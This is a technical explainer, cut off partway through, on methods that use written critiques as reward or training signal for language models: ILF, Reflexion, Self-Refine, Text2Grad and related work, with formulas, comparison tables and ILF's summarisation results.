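# Verbal feedback as reward in language model reinforcement learning

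## What does it mean to use verbal feedback as a reward?

Verbal feedback is an evaluation of a language model's output in ordinary language, such as "the summary is clear but the date is wrong". Chatbot users often give it, and compilers, test suites and other language models produce it too. Since about 2022, researchers have developed methods that use such feedback to improve large language models, alongside or in place of the numerical scores that reinforcement learning normally uses. The methods differ in who or what produces the feedback, how much of the output it covers, and whether the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) change. Many of the papers call the feedback a "reward" or its effect "reinforcement", but only some of the methods fit the exact meanings these words have in reinforcement learning.

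### A summary with one wrong word

Suppose a language model receives the minutes of a library committee that met on 12 May, and produces this summary:

> The library committee met to discuss opening hours. The meeting took place in March. Members voted to open on Sundays.

Suppose a reader replies to a three-sentence summary, "Clear and short, but the meeting was in May, not March." Verbal feedback like this on a particular output is a critique. A new version of the output written in response, such as the same summary with "March" changed to "May", is a refinement. The reader could also have given the summary three stars or ranked it below another one, but a rating or rank alone is not verbal feedback.

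The critique praises the whole, shows where the mistake is and gives the right word. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places text feedback midway between a score and a demonstration because it can locate an error or suggest a fix, yet takes less work than writing out the correct answer.

### How training changes a language model

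A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning has a name for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions: a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

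$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The simplest way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning. Someone supplies a prompt and a good output, and training raises the probability of each token in that output by minimising the loss $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that this is the same loss as in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to continue text from the internet, except that it leaves out the prompt's tokens. Supervised fine-tuning needs a good output to copy, so it can't use a bad summary until someone corrects it.

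Reinforcement learning needs only a verdict on what the model itself produced. The verdict takes the form of a scalar reward, a single number that measures how good an output is. For a maths problem or a piece of code, a program can often compute the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution or by running tests. For a summary there is usually no such program, so developers train a reward model. Human labellers look at two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one, $y_c$, over the other, $y_r$. A second network then learns to give the chosen output the higher score $r$. The usual formula for this, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability of the labeller's choice at

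$$P(y_c \succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until the choices the labellers actually made come out as likely as possible.

With a reward in hand, the policy gradient gives the direction in which to move the weights so that the average reward $J$ goes up:

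$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right]$$

The expectation is over prompts and the outputs the model samples for them. $A_t$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the result was than a baseline such as the average reward. A positive advantage makes the token at position $t$ more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The expression doesn't include a derivative of the reward, so the reward can be a labeller's rating or the output of a program. If every $A_t$ equals 1 and the text comes from an outside source instead of the model, the expression reduces to supervised fine-tuning.

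### The standard algorithms

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes several gradient steps on each batch of outputs. To limit how far the policy changes, it stops a token from contributing to the update once the token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction the advantage favours. PPO also trains a value function, an extra network that predicts the eventual reward from each position in the text, so that different tokens in one answer can receive different advantages.

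Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes the value function. The model generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The original version also divides this difference by the group's standard deviation, but a later variant, Dr. GRPO, does not.

Take four summaries of the library minutes: three have the right month and earn a reward of 1, while the March summary earns 0. The mean is 0.75. Without the division, the March summary has an advantage of −0.75, and GRPO lowers the probability of all its tokens, including those of the two faultless sentences. Similar sentences also occur in the summaries with an advantage of +0.25, so over many samples the blame should gather on the word "March", but one sample cannot single it out. Working out which parts of an output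 deserve the praise or blame is known as credit assignment, and it accounts for much of the interest in critiques. (If all four summaries had made the same mistake, all four advantages would be zero and GRPO would have nothing to learn from.)

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy trained to maximise its score without constraint drifts towards text that scores well but isn't what people want. Many recipes therefore include a KL penalty, maximising the expected reward minus $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model from which training started, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert notes that many developers now omit the penalty when training on problems with checkable answers.

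Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works from the same pairs of chosen and rejected outputs as a reward model but never trains one separately. The policy that best solves the KL-penalised problem has a known formula, and rearranging that formula expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry model leaves a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the pairs:

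$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c)-\hat r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$ is the rewritten reward. It omits a term that is the same for both outputs and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. An output scores high if the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference model does.

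Rejection sampling is simpler still. The language model generates multiple answers to each prompt (successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more), a reward model scores them, and the language model is then trained on the best ones with supervised fine-tuning. Best-of-N sampling generates and scores answers in the same way, but returns the best one to the user without updating the model's weights.

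### Four uses for one critique

None of these algorithms can directly use a sentence like "Clear and short, but the meeting was in May, not March." The policy gradient needs a number, DPO needs a pair of responses, and supervised fine-tuning needs a text to copy. In *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback in text generation, Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues point out that training on feedback directly requires casting it as an optimisation problem first. This is immediate for a score, but a critique needs an intermediate step, and researchers have found four ways to handle it.

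The most direct way is to put the critique into the model's context and ask for another try. The prompt now contains the minutes, the first summary and the reader's sentence. The next answer is feedback-conditioned, meaning that the model generates it with the feedback in its input. Most current models would correct the month. The model's weights don't change, so the correction lasts only as long as the text stays in the context, and the model is just as likely to make the mistake on the next set of minutes. Two examples of this approach are Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own draft, and Reflexion, which carries notes on past failures into new attempts at a task.

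A critique can also help make training text. In Scheurer and colleagues' Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), a model writes several refinements in response to a human critique, and the one that best matches the feedback is used for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning text leaves out the critique. Chain of Hindsight keeps the feedback in the training text, where the model sees outputs of different quality along with words that compare them, and learns to produce an output given those words. Fernandes and colleagues write the loss for this kind of training as $-\log p_\theta(y\mid f,x)$, where $f$ is the feedback, which is the supervised fine-tuning loss with the feedback added to the prompt.

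Another option is to convert the critique into numbers. A judge (a language model that evaluates outputs) might read the reader's sentence and return 0.5 for the whole summary, or 1, 0 and 1 for its three sentences. PPO or GRPO can then use these numbers as rewards. The critique's wording does not determine the score, since a judge whose instructions stress accuracy could just as reasonably return 0.2. The conversion also loses some of the critique's content. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a complaint about redundancy and a complaint about typos may both become 0.8.

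In the remaining use, the model learns the critique itself or the behaviour that the critique brings about. In feedback modelling, the model receives the minutes and the faulty summary, and training raises the probability of each token in the reader's reply. The idea predates large language models. Fernandes and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a dialogue system to predict what people wrote about its answers. Song and colleagues use the idea as an additional objective during reinforcement learning, reasoning that every token in a critique of a failed attempt supplies a training signal.

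They also propose a form of self-distillation, which means training a model that lacks some extra information to imitate the same model when it has that information. The model writes a first summary $y_0$, receives the critique $c_0$, and uses both to write a second summary $y_1$. Training then raises the probability of $y_1$ given only the minutes if $y_1$ got a higher reward than the average first attempt, and lowers it if the reward was lower. If this works, the model gets the month right on its first attempt, without a critique.

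### When the reward is literal

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number. Luo and colleagues open their paper with Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which says that all goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. They then argue that language models no longer need feedback in that form. By the ordinary standard, a critique serves as a reward only if it becomes a number and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase that number on average. Scoring the March summary at 0.5 based on the reader's sentence and passing that score to PPO meets this standard.

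ILF, Chain of Hindsight, Self-Refine and Reflexion do not maximise a reward. ILF and Chain of Hindsight maximise the likelihood of certain texts, and Self-Refine runs no training algorithm. In these methods "reward" means roughly "information about quality that leads to better output", so the guarantees and known failures of reward maximisation do not automatically carry over.

The boundary between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is not entirely firm, because supervised fine-tuning is closely related to the policy gradient. Song and colleagues show that fine-tuning on successful refinements, which they attribute to Scheurer and colleagues and class as rejection sampling, is a special case of their own reinforcement learning objective, with a reward of 1 for a refinement worth keeping, 0 for any other, and no baseline. ILF could be called reinforcement learning on that basis,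 but the reward would still come from the step that selects refinements, while the critique makes a good refinement more likely. The full method of Song and colleagues is reinforcement learning by any definition, and it doesn't use the critique as the reward either. Its reward is a separate number between 0 and 1 that rates each answer against the original prompt.

The phrase "verbal reinforcement" goes back to *Reflexion: Language Agents with Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). Reflexion reinforces agents "not by updating weights" but through linguistic feedback. An agent attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. A language model then reads the score and the record of the attempt and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The reflection goes into a memory, usually limited to one to three entries, which the agent has in its context at the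 next attempt. Reflexion therefore converts a scalar reward into verbal feedback, while PPO would require the reverse.

Shinn and colleagues use reinforcement learning terms because they define the policy as the model's weights together with the contents of the memory. Under that definition, a new reflection changes the policy. They also liken the reflection to a "semantic" gradient because it points to a concrete improvement, though nothing in the loop computes a gradient. They acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success.

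Later authors have used the term "verbal reinforcement" more broadly. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) credit it to Shinn and colleagues and extend it to any method in which verbal feedback shapes an agent's outputs, its learned policy or the specification of its task. Their survey covers written task descriptions, Self-Refine and even DPO, which they treat as the most compressed case because it reduces a comparative judgement to a single scalar. DPO doesn't fit easily under the word "verbal", since a record that one answer beat another may contain no written evaluation. In current papers, the term can therefore refer to anything from a note in a prompt to a gradient step on a preference pair.

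## How can the methods be classified?

Methods can be classified by who or what produced the feedback, which unit of the output it applies to, and what remains after it is used. These properties describe a method more precisely than the label "verbal reinforcement" does, and one rarely determines the others. For example, a reader's comment on a summary may end up in a prompt, a memory file or the model's weights, and so may a compiler's error message.

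### Source, granularity and persistence

The feedback source is whoever or whatever produced the evaluation in its earliest recorded form: a human, another language model, the model itself, or the environment, which includes tests, compilers and tools. The model itself counts as the source only if one network produced both the output and the evaluation. If developers train a second network to imitate human critics, the source is another language model, however many human judgements went into its training. Feedback can also pass through more than one source. For example, when a test suite reports a failure and a language model then explains it in a paragraph, it helps to note the sources of the verdict and the wording separately.

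Granularity is the size of the unit that the feedback applies to: a whole sequence, an utterance, a segment such as a sentence, or a single token. It can be determined from the stored data. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), each ILF record holds a Reddit post, a model's summary of it and an annotator's critique. The record doesn't mark a position in the summary, so the critique applies to the whole sequence. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), annotators for Fine-Grained RLHF marked errors. Each record holds the error type and the start and end positions of the faulty passage, so the feedback applies to a segment.

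The training paradigm determines what persists after feedback. This can be tested by clearing the model's input and giving it a new prompt. If it answers with the same probabilities as before the feedback, nothing has persisted. If its behaviour differs only when the software adds stored text to the input, a memory or a prompt has persisted. If it differs on the new prompt alone, the weights have changed. Memories also differ in which inputs they apply to. Reflexion carries its notes to the next attempt at the same task, while Fernandes and colleagues describe systems that keep a bank of past feedback, look up comments on similar inputs and add them to the prompt for a new one.

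### The form given and the form received

The classification needs one entry for the form in which people or programs give feedback and another for the form in which the learner receives it, because the two may differ. Feedback may be given as text, a label, a rank or a number. The definitions in Fernandes and colleagues' survey allow for this difference. Feedback is a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a member of some set, which could contain scores, rankings or sentences. A model trained to predict the feedback usually returns a number, but the human feedback used to train it can have any format, provided that a suitable loss function connects the two.

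The table below covers ten methods. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) has a model grade its own answers and then trains it on the results. The last four methods date from 2025 and 2026. The feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues learns to produce the kind of answer that a given comment would fit. *TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns critiques into rewards for particular phrases. Reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF) is Song and colleagues' method. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) trains a model to match the token probabilities that the same model assigns after seeing feedback on its attempt.

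| Method | Source | Form given | Granularity | Form received by the learner | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILF | Human | Critique | Sequence | Refinement, without the critique | New weights |
| Chain of Hindsight | Human | Rank or rating | Sequence | Template sentences beside the outputs | New weights |
| Reflexion | The model itself, often after a verdict from elsewhere | Success or failure, then a written reflection | Sequence | Text in the input | A memory, usually of one to three reflections |
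| Self-Refine | The model itself | Critique, with scores for some tasks | Sequence | Text in the input | Nothing |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | Human | Labelled spans | Segment; sequence for missing information | Numbers from three reward models | New weights |
| Self-Rewarding | The model itself | Short justification and a score out of 5 | Sequence | Rank: one better and one worse answer | New weights |
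| Feedback-conditional policy | Another language model | Critique | Sequence | Text in the input | New weights |
| Text2Grad | Another language model | Critique with labelled spans | Segment | +1, 0 or −1 for each token | New weights |
| RLTF | Another language model | Critique, with a separate reward | Sequence | The reward, plus a revised answer to learn from or the critique as text to predict | New weights |
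| SDPO | Environment | Text such as error messages | Sequence | Token probabilities from the same model with the feedback in its input | New weights |

### Labels, templates and discarded reasons

Fine-Grained RLHF is included in the comparison because its feedback is granular, but its annotators do not write critiques. In the main experiment, they read long answers to questions and marked three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages; statements that were wrong or unsupported by the supplied sources; and missing information, which applies to the answer as a whole. A label such as "incorrect fact" is not verbal feedback in the strict sense. The annotators also wrote a corrected version of each answer, but this is a revision rather than an evaluation.

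The learner receives feedback on slightly different units from those the annotators marked. On 300 answers that two people marked independently, Wu and colleagues found little agreement about exactly where an error began and ended, but the annotators agreed reasonably well on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant and whether a sentence contained a factual error. The reward models therefore score sub-sentences, sentences and whole answers. In a second experiment, on reducing toxic language, an existing toxicity classifier scores the text after each new sentence, without any hand annotation.

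In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) turned human preference rankings into sentences for the learner to read. They began with data on which of two outputs people preferred, and their software placed the outputs in templates that introduce one as "a good summary" and the other as "a worse summary". They note that people could in theory supply open-ended feedback, but they chose templates for this study. One reader might dislike the library summary for its wrong month and another for its dull prose, and the learner would receive the same sentence in both cases. The wording could still help, since a pretrained model already has some grasp of "good" and "worse", but any benefit would come from those familiar words, because the template doesn't explain the preference.

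Self-Rewarding produces more verbal feedback but keeps less of it for training. The model writes four candidate answers to each question and evaluates each one three times. In each evaluation, it is prompted to justify its verdict in up to 100 words and then give a score. Yuan and colleagues use only the answers with the highest and lowest average scores for DPO, and they discard the pair if those scores are equal. A justification that identified the wrong month could affect the pair only through the score, which the model produces with the justification in context.

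Before the model grades its own answers, it learns to judge from 1,630 example evaluations of answers that people wrote, each with a justification. A fine-tuned model produced these evaluations, and Yuan and colleagues kept those whose scores ranked the answers as human raters had. Later rounds of training use only preference pairs, not justifications. Human judgement therefore enters through the starting data, although the model itself provides the feedback in the main loop.

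### Words from one source and a verdict from another

Reflexion and Self-Refine both have a model comment on its own work, but Reflexion often uses outside information too. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, the software compares the agent's answer with the correct one and reports success or failure. On AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, a fixed rule can trigger reflection when the agent has repeated the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or has taken more than 30 actions. Reflexion also tries a language model as the judge on AlfWorld. For programming tasks, the model writes its own tests.

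The model writes the feedback in all these cases, but the verdict on its work comes from an answer key, a rule or a model. An answer key can reveal a failure that an agent might never have found by rereading its work. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reports that its method gained almost nothing on maths problems when the model had to find its own errors, but more than 5% when an external source could identify wrong answers. Listing "the model itself" as the feedback source for both methods would hide this difference unless the entry also noted where the verdict came from.

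In Text2Grad, GPT-4o writes critiques of sample outputs and lists the good and poor passages. A smaller model learns to produce both, then supplies the feedback during reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues present the method as suitable for human critiques too and mention experiments with human feedback, but the feedback in the main pipeline comes from another language model.

### A comment on the whole answer that names one word

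Many sequence-level critiques are as precise as the reader's comment on the library summary, which covers the whole text but identifies the faulty word. The example critiques in Self-Refine's prompts identify concrete phrases to change, and Scheurer and colleagues asked their annotators to address the single most important shortcoming of each summary. However, the stored record doesn't include the position of the text that the critique refers to. A language model can find that text when the critique is in its input, but PPO cannot.

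Text2Grad adds the missing positions by having a model list good and poor passages based on its critique. Each token in a good passage then receives a reward of +1, and each token in a poor one −1. If the poor passage were "in March" and only the month were wrong, both words would still receive −1. The rewards are token-level, but the judgement applies to the whole phrase. This mismatch is larger in SDPO, where one error message about a whole program can produce a different training signal at every token, because the message changes the model's predictions by different amounts at different points. A dense training signal therefore does not show that the original feedback was fine-grained.

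### How other surveys sort the field

Fernandes and colleagues classify human feedback along four axes. The first is its format, which can be numbers, rankings, natural language or specialised types such as corrections. The second is its objective, which is usually to make the model more helpful or less harmful. The third is whether developers use it in training or when the model produces answers, and the fourth is whether they apply it directly or first train a model to predict it. Among training methods, Fernandes and colleagues place ILF under imitation learning, which fine-tunes on outputs treated as good, and Chain of Hindsight under joint-feedback modelling, which also uses the feedback attached to bad outputs.

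The objective does little to distinguish the ten methods in the table, since most of the experiments aim for better answers in general. The source of the feedback is not one of the survey's four axes, because the survey mainly covers human feedback and treats AI feedback as a separate, young field. That was reasonable in 2023, but six of the ten methods now rely on language models to write the feedback.

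Research on human learning offers a more detailed way to describe the feedback itself. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) draws on a review of 15 educational models of feedback to build FELT, which stands for feedback, errors, learner and task. The same literature gives a reason for caution, because Kluger and DeNisi (1996) found that feedback harmed learners' performance in 38% of the cases they analysed.

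FELT divides the content of feedback into four areas: what the learner got right or wrong (learner status), the correct answer or an example of one (the goal), instructions for the next attempt (procedural), and background information (peripheral). In the reader's sentence about the library summary, "clear and short" and "not March" concern learner status, and "in May" gives part of the goal. "Check every date against the minutes" would be procedural.

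Ten further dimensions describe how a person or program presents that content:

- *Granularity* is the level of detail, from general remarks down to single tokens.
- *Applicability of instructions* records whether there are instructions and whether the learner can use them.
- *Answer coverage* is how much of the learner's answer the feedback reflects.
- *Target coverage* is how much of the desired result it takes into account.
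- *Criteria* are the standards of judgement, such as fluency.
- *Information novelty* is how much of the content is new to the learner.
- *Purpose* is either to improve performance or to clarify the task.
- *Style* is the type of language, from plain to technical.
- *Valence* is positive for achievement and negative where the learner needs to improve.
- *Mode* distinguishes text alone from text combined with images or other media.

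"Granularity" means something different here than in the table. FELT classes the reader's critique as word-level because it discusses a word, although its record applies to the whole sequence. FELT can also distinguish comments that would share a row in the table, such as "the date is wrong" and "change March to May", which makes it better suited to studying which wording helps. Borges and colleagues acknowledge that experiments have not yet confirmed that all ten dimensions affect how models respond. Some of their placements are also disputable. They list Reflexion only under learner status, but Shinn and colleagues describe reflections in which the agent names the action it should have taken, which is useful as an instruction for the next attempt.

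Seven of the 15 educational models treat the source of feedback as important. Borges and colleagues argue that source matters differently for language models, because a model receives information about the source only if the input text states it, which makes source part of the content. This is true for the learner, which receives the same tokens whether a teacher or a program wrote the sentence. But the source still matters to whoever designs the training, since it affects the cost of the feedback, its error rate and the chance that the critic and the learner make the same mistakes.

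*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, comes closest to the scheme in the table. It divides feedback mainly by form, into ordinal feedback such as rankings, cardinal feedback such as scores, and linguistic feedback. It also classifies feedback by source, granularity, and interaction structure (whether the feedback is on a single turn or on a longer exchange or series of tool calls). The survey further divides linguistic feedback into prescriptive, which supplies an improved text, and descriptive, which comments on the existing one. Only descriptive feedback is verbal feedback in the strict sense. The survey divides training methods mainly by whether they use a reward model, so Reflexion and Self-Refine share a category with ILF, although only ILF changes the model's weights.

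Tayal and colleagues instead sort methods by when language takes effect. Their three groups are language that defines a task beforehand, language that guides the model during an attempt, and language that changes its weights in training. In their example of a coding agent, a bug description sets the goal, error messages guide revisions, and records of successes and failures later become training data. This resembles sorting methods by what persists, but the first group includes language that isn't feedback. One of their examples, "You are in a room with two doors", doesn't evaluate anything the model has produced.

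Tayal and colleagues order the methods in the training group from least to most compression of language. Feedback-conditioned modelling keeps the whole critique, self-improvement uses judgements to select outputs, process supervision keeps a score for each reasoning step, and preference shaping keeps one comparison between two answers. The ordering makes the loss of information easy to see, but it mixes the form of the feedback with its granularity. Process supervision retains more than preference shaping because it has more numbers, and neither needs to retain any words. Some methods are also hard to place. ILF is grouped with methods that keep the whole critique, although its fine-tuning text omits the critique, as the survey notes. Self-Rewarding is listed under self-improvement, which the survey describes as fine-tuning on selected outputs, but its later rounds use DPO, so it fits at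 least as well under preference shaping, the most compressed group.

The survey's broad use of "verbal" is a larger difficulty, because a preference pair need not come from anything written. Tayal and colleagues illustrate preference training with the judgement "Response A is better than B because it addresses the edge case", and a pair made from that sentence would be compressed language. But they also apply the term "verbal preferences" to the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared short video clips.

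The broad definition also affects which results count as evidence for verbal feedback. Tayal and colleagues cite InstructGPT as an early success. This 1.3-billion-parameter model outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 after training on human preferences. According to Fernandes and colleagues, those preferences were rankings of alternative responses, so the result supports learning from rankings but cannot show that written comments add anything. Testing whether comments help requires comparing them with rankings or scores alone, which is impossible if all three count as verbal.

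Tayal and colleagues chose not to classify methods by the source of the feedback because the same feedback can have very different effects depending on when a system uses it. An error message in a prompt may fix one program, while the same message in training may change how the model writes many later ones. This is a good reason to record timing, but source also matters, since feedback from different sources can have different effects at the same stage. Tayal and colleagues themselves divide the methods that work during an attempt largely by the source of the critique, including the model itself, external tools and other models. They report that self-critique gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, whereas with accurate tool output the main risk is that the model misidentifies the cause of the error.

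## How is a written critique turned into fine-tuning data?

Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) turns a critique into fine-tuning data by having a language model rewrite the criticised text. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tried the idea with 100 critiques in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), then named the method and tested it with 5,000 in a 2023 paper. Both papers used versions of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and a companion study on code used a small open model from 2022. These are early results, and far stronger models have since replaced the ones used.

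### One round of ILF

The library summary that put a May meeting in March would go through the loop as follows:

1. A model reads the minutes and writes the faulty summary.
2. A person compares it with the minutes and writes, "Clear and short, but the meeting was in May, not March."
3. A refinement model receives the minutes, the summary and the critique, and writes several new versions.
4. A judge picks the version that best incorporates the critique.
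5. Fine-tuning raises the probability of that version given the minutes alone.

Suppose the refinement model writes five versions. The first changes only "March" to "May". The second deletes the sentence about the date, the third polishes the wording but keeps "March", and the fourth corrects the month but leaves out the vote on Sunday opening. The fifth says that the meeting took place "in May, not March", which would puzzle anyone who hadn't seen the first draft. If the judge works well, it picks the first version. The fine-tuned model can then summarise other minutes, people can criticise those summaries, and the process repeats.

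In the 2023 experiments, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, which the papers call FeedME, wrote the drafts and refinements and also acted as the judge. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for FeedME, so the experiments fine-tuned the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the results. The critiques meant to improve the original GPT-3 therefore described FeedME's mistakes.

The loop works only if the model can follow a critique, which couldn't be assumed at the time. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by asking models to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence and change nothing else. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 ± 1.3% of the time (the ± figures in these papers are standard errors). A version with 6.7 billion parameters scored 8.2%, and smaller ones scored less than 2%. The researchers conclude that only large models incorporate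 feedback accurately, though even the largest failed most of the time.

### Selecting a refinement

In 2022 the researchers generated 20 refinements per critique and kept the one whose embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, was closest to the critique's. This can work when a critique describes what the text should contain, as many of theirs did. It suits the comment on the library summary less well, because that comment mentions both the right month and the wrong one.

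The method failed on the more varied critiques of the 2023 dataset, which came from 31 hired annotators. Human evaluators preferred its choice to a randomly chosen refinement only 48.3 ± 3.0% of the time. Scheurer and colleagues replaced it with a judge that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the new text incorporates the feedback on the initial text. The score is the probability of "Yes" as a share of the two answers:

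$$R=\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})}$$

The refinement chosen by this score beat a random one 56.0 ± 3.0% of the time, averaged over five wordings of the question. Choosing the longest refinement did better, at 65.0 ± 2.7%, probably because 77% of the critiques were about coverage, meaning the summary left out something important, and a longer summary has room for more. The researchers considered length a trick specific to this task and used the judge in their main experiments.

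### The derivation

Scheurer and colleagues present the loop as a way to move the policy towards an ideal distribution of outputs. For a prompt $x$, this target gives each output $y$ a probability that grows with its quality $R(x,y)$:

$$p^*(y\mid x)\propto \exp\big(\lambda R(x,y)\big)$$

A larger $\lambda$ concentrates the probability on the best outputs. The aim is to minimise the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target to the policy, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Since the target does not depend on the weights $\theta$, this amounts to minimising

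$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{y}p^*(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

which is supervised fine-tuning on samples from the target. Nobody can sample from the target directly, so the derivation uses importance sampling: it draws outputs from another distribution, the proposal $q$, and gives each one the weight $p^*(y\mid x)/q(y\mid x)$ to correct for the difference. The estimate is less noisy when $q$ is close to $p^*$, and the critiques serve to bring it closer. With $y_0$ for the draft, $f$ for the critique, $y_1$ for the refinement and $\pi_\psi$ for the refinement model, the proposal is

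$$q(y_1\mid x)=\sum_{y_0,\,f}\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\;p(f\mid x,y_0)\;\pi_\psi(y_1\mid x,y_0,f)$$

A model that has read the critique "the meeting was in May" should write a correct summary more often than one that has seen only the minutes. In this account, the critique makes good training examples easier to find but does not otherwise affect the loss.

Several approximations separate this mathematics from the procedure the researchers ran:

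- **The proposal is treated as constant.** The weights require the value of $q(y_1\mid x)$, which sums over every possible draft and critique. The researchers assume that it is the same for every refinement because the human feedback is good. But equally good refinements can still differ greatly in how likely the model is to write them.
- **The judge's score replaces true quality.** The judge sees the draft and the critique and mainly assesses whether the refinement follows the critique. A refinement could fix the month, introduce another error and still score well.
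- **A handful of samples stands in for all possible outputs.** The weights of the refinements for one prompt are rescaled to add up to 1, so each becomes $\exp(\lambda R_i)/\sum_j \exp(\lambda R_j)$.
- **$\lambda$ goes to infinity.** If the five library refinements scored 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best would have a weight of 0.29 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.93 at $\lambda=10$. In the limit it has all the weight.

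The remaining term, $-\mathbb{E}_x\log\pi_\theta(y_1^*\mid x)$, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the selected refinement $y_1^*$. An infinite $\lambda$ also excludes good but second-best outputs from the target, so any diversity has to come from chance variation in the drafts, critiques and refinements. This weakens Scheurer and colleagues' claim that ILF learns a diverse set of good outputs, whereas reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest reward.

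The same paper also derives ILF as Bayesian inference. The goal is to maximise the probability that an output is of high quality, by alternating between improving the proposal distribution with critiques and refinements and fine-tuning the policy to match it. Earlier work had shown that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can also be read as Bayesian inference, so the two methods share a framework. The derivation still assumes that critiques are informative enough to make refinements better than drafts, which has to be tested by experiment.

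### Results on summarisation

The 2022 experiment used Reddit posts, and the researchers wrote all 100 critiques themselves. Evaluators preferred summaries from GPT-3 fine-tuned on the selected refinements to the Reddit users' own summaries 51.0 ± 5.0% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The rate was 44.0 ± 5.0% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the uncorrected drafts and 35.0 ± 4.8% for the instruction-tuned model that wrote those drafts. The test covered only 100 posts, and the researchers also judged the final summaries.

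The 2023 study used independent evaluators, 698 test posts and a harder standard of comparison: new reference summaries written by its annotators. Evaluators preferred these to the Reddit users' own summaries 72.0 ± 3.2% of the time. The table shows how often each method beat the new references after training on 5,000 examples. The two columns come from separate human evaluations, and a dash marks a percentage not given in the paper.

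| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME, without further training | 22.5 ± 1.6% | – |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the drafts | 27.3 ± 1.7% | – |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9 ± 1.7% | 35.4 ± 1.8% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3 ± 1.7% | 36.0 ± 1.8% |
| Best of 64 FeedME summaries, chosen by a reward model | – | 45.1 ± 1.9% |
| ILF, then best of 64 | – | 50.8 ± 1.9% |

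ILF seems to have done about as well as fine-tuning on human summaries, even though the human summaries were better than the refinements. Scheurer and colleagues emphasise that ILF won, but its lead was only 2.4 points in one evaluation and 0.6 in the other. The refinements may have worked well because GPT-3 assigned them a higher probability than human prose and could imitate them more easily. With only 100 critiques, ILF scored 19.6 ± 1.5%, level with fine-tuning on the drafts and below FeedME, so the promising 2022 result did not carry over.

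Choosing the best of 64 summaries with a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than ILF alone, but it required generating 64 summaries for every post. Combining the two methods worked best, which suggests that they had learned partly different things. Comparisons were also much quicker to collect, taking annotators about 62 seconds each, compared with 183 for a critique and 196 for writing an ideal summary. On this task, writing a critique was therefore only about 13 seconds faster than writing the summary itself.

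### How much the critique contributed

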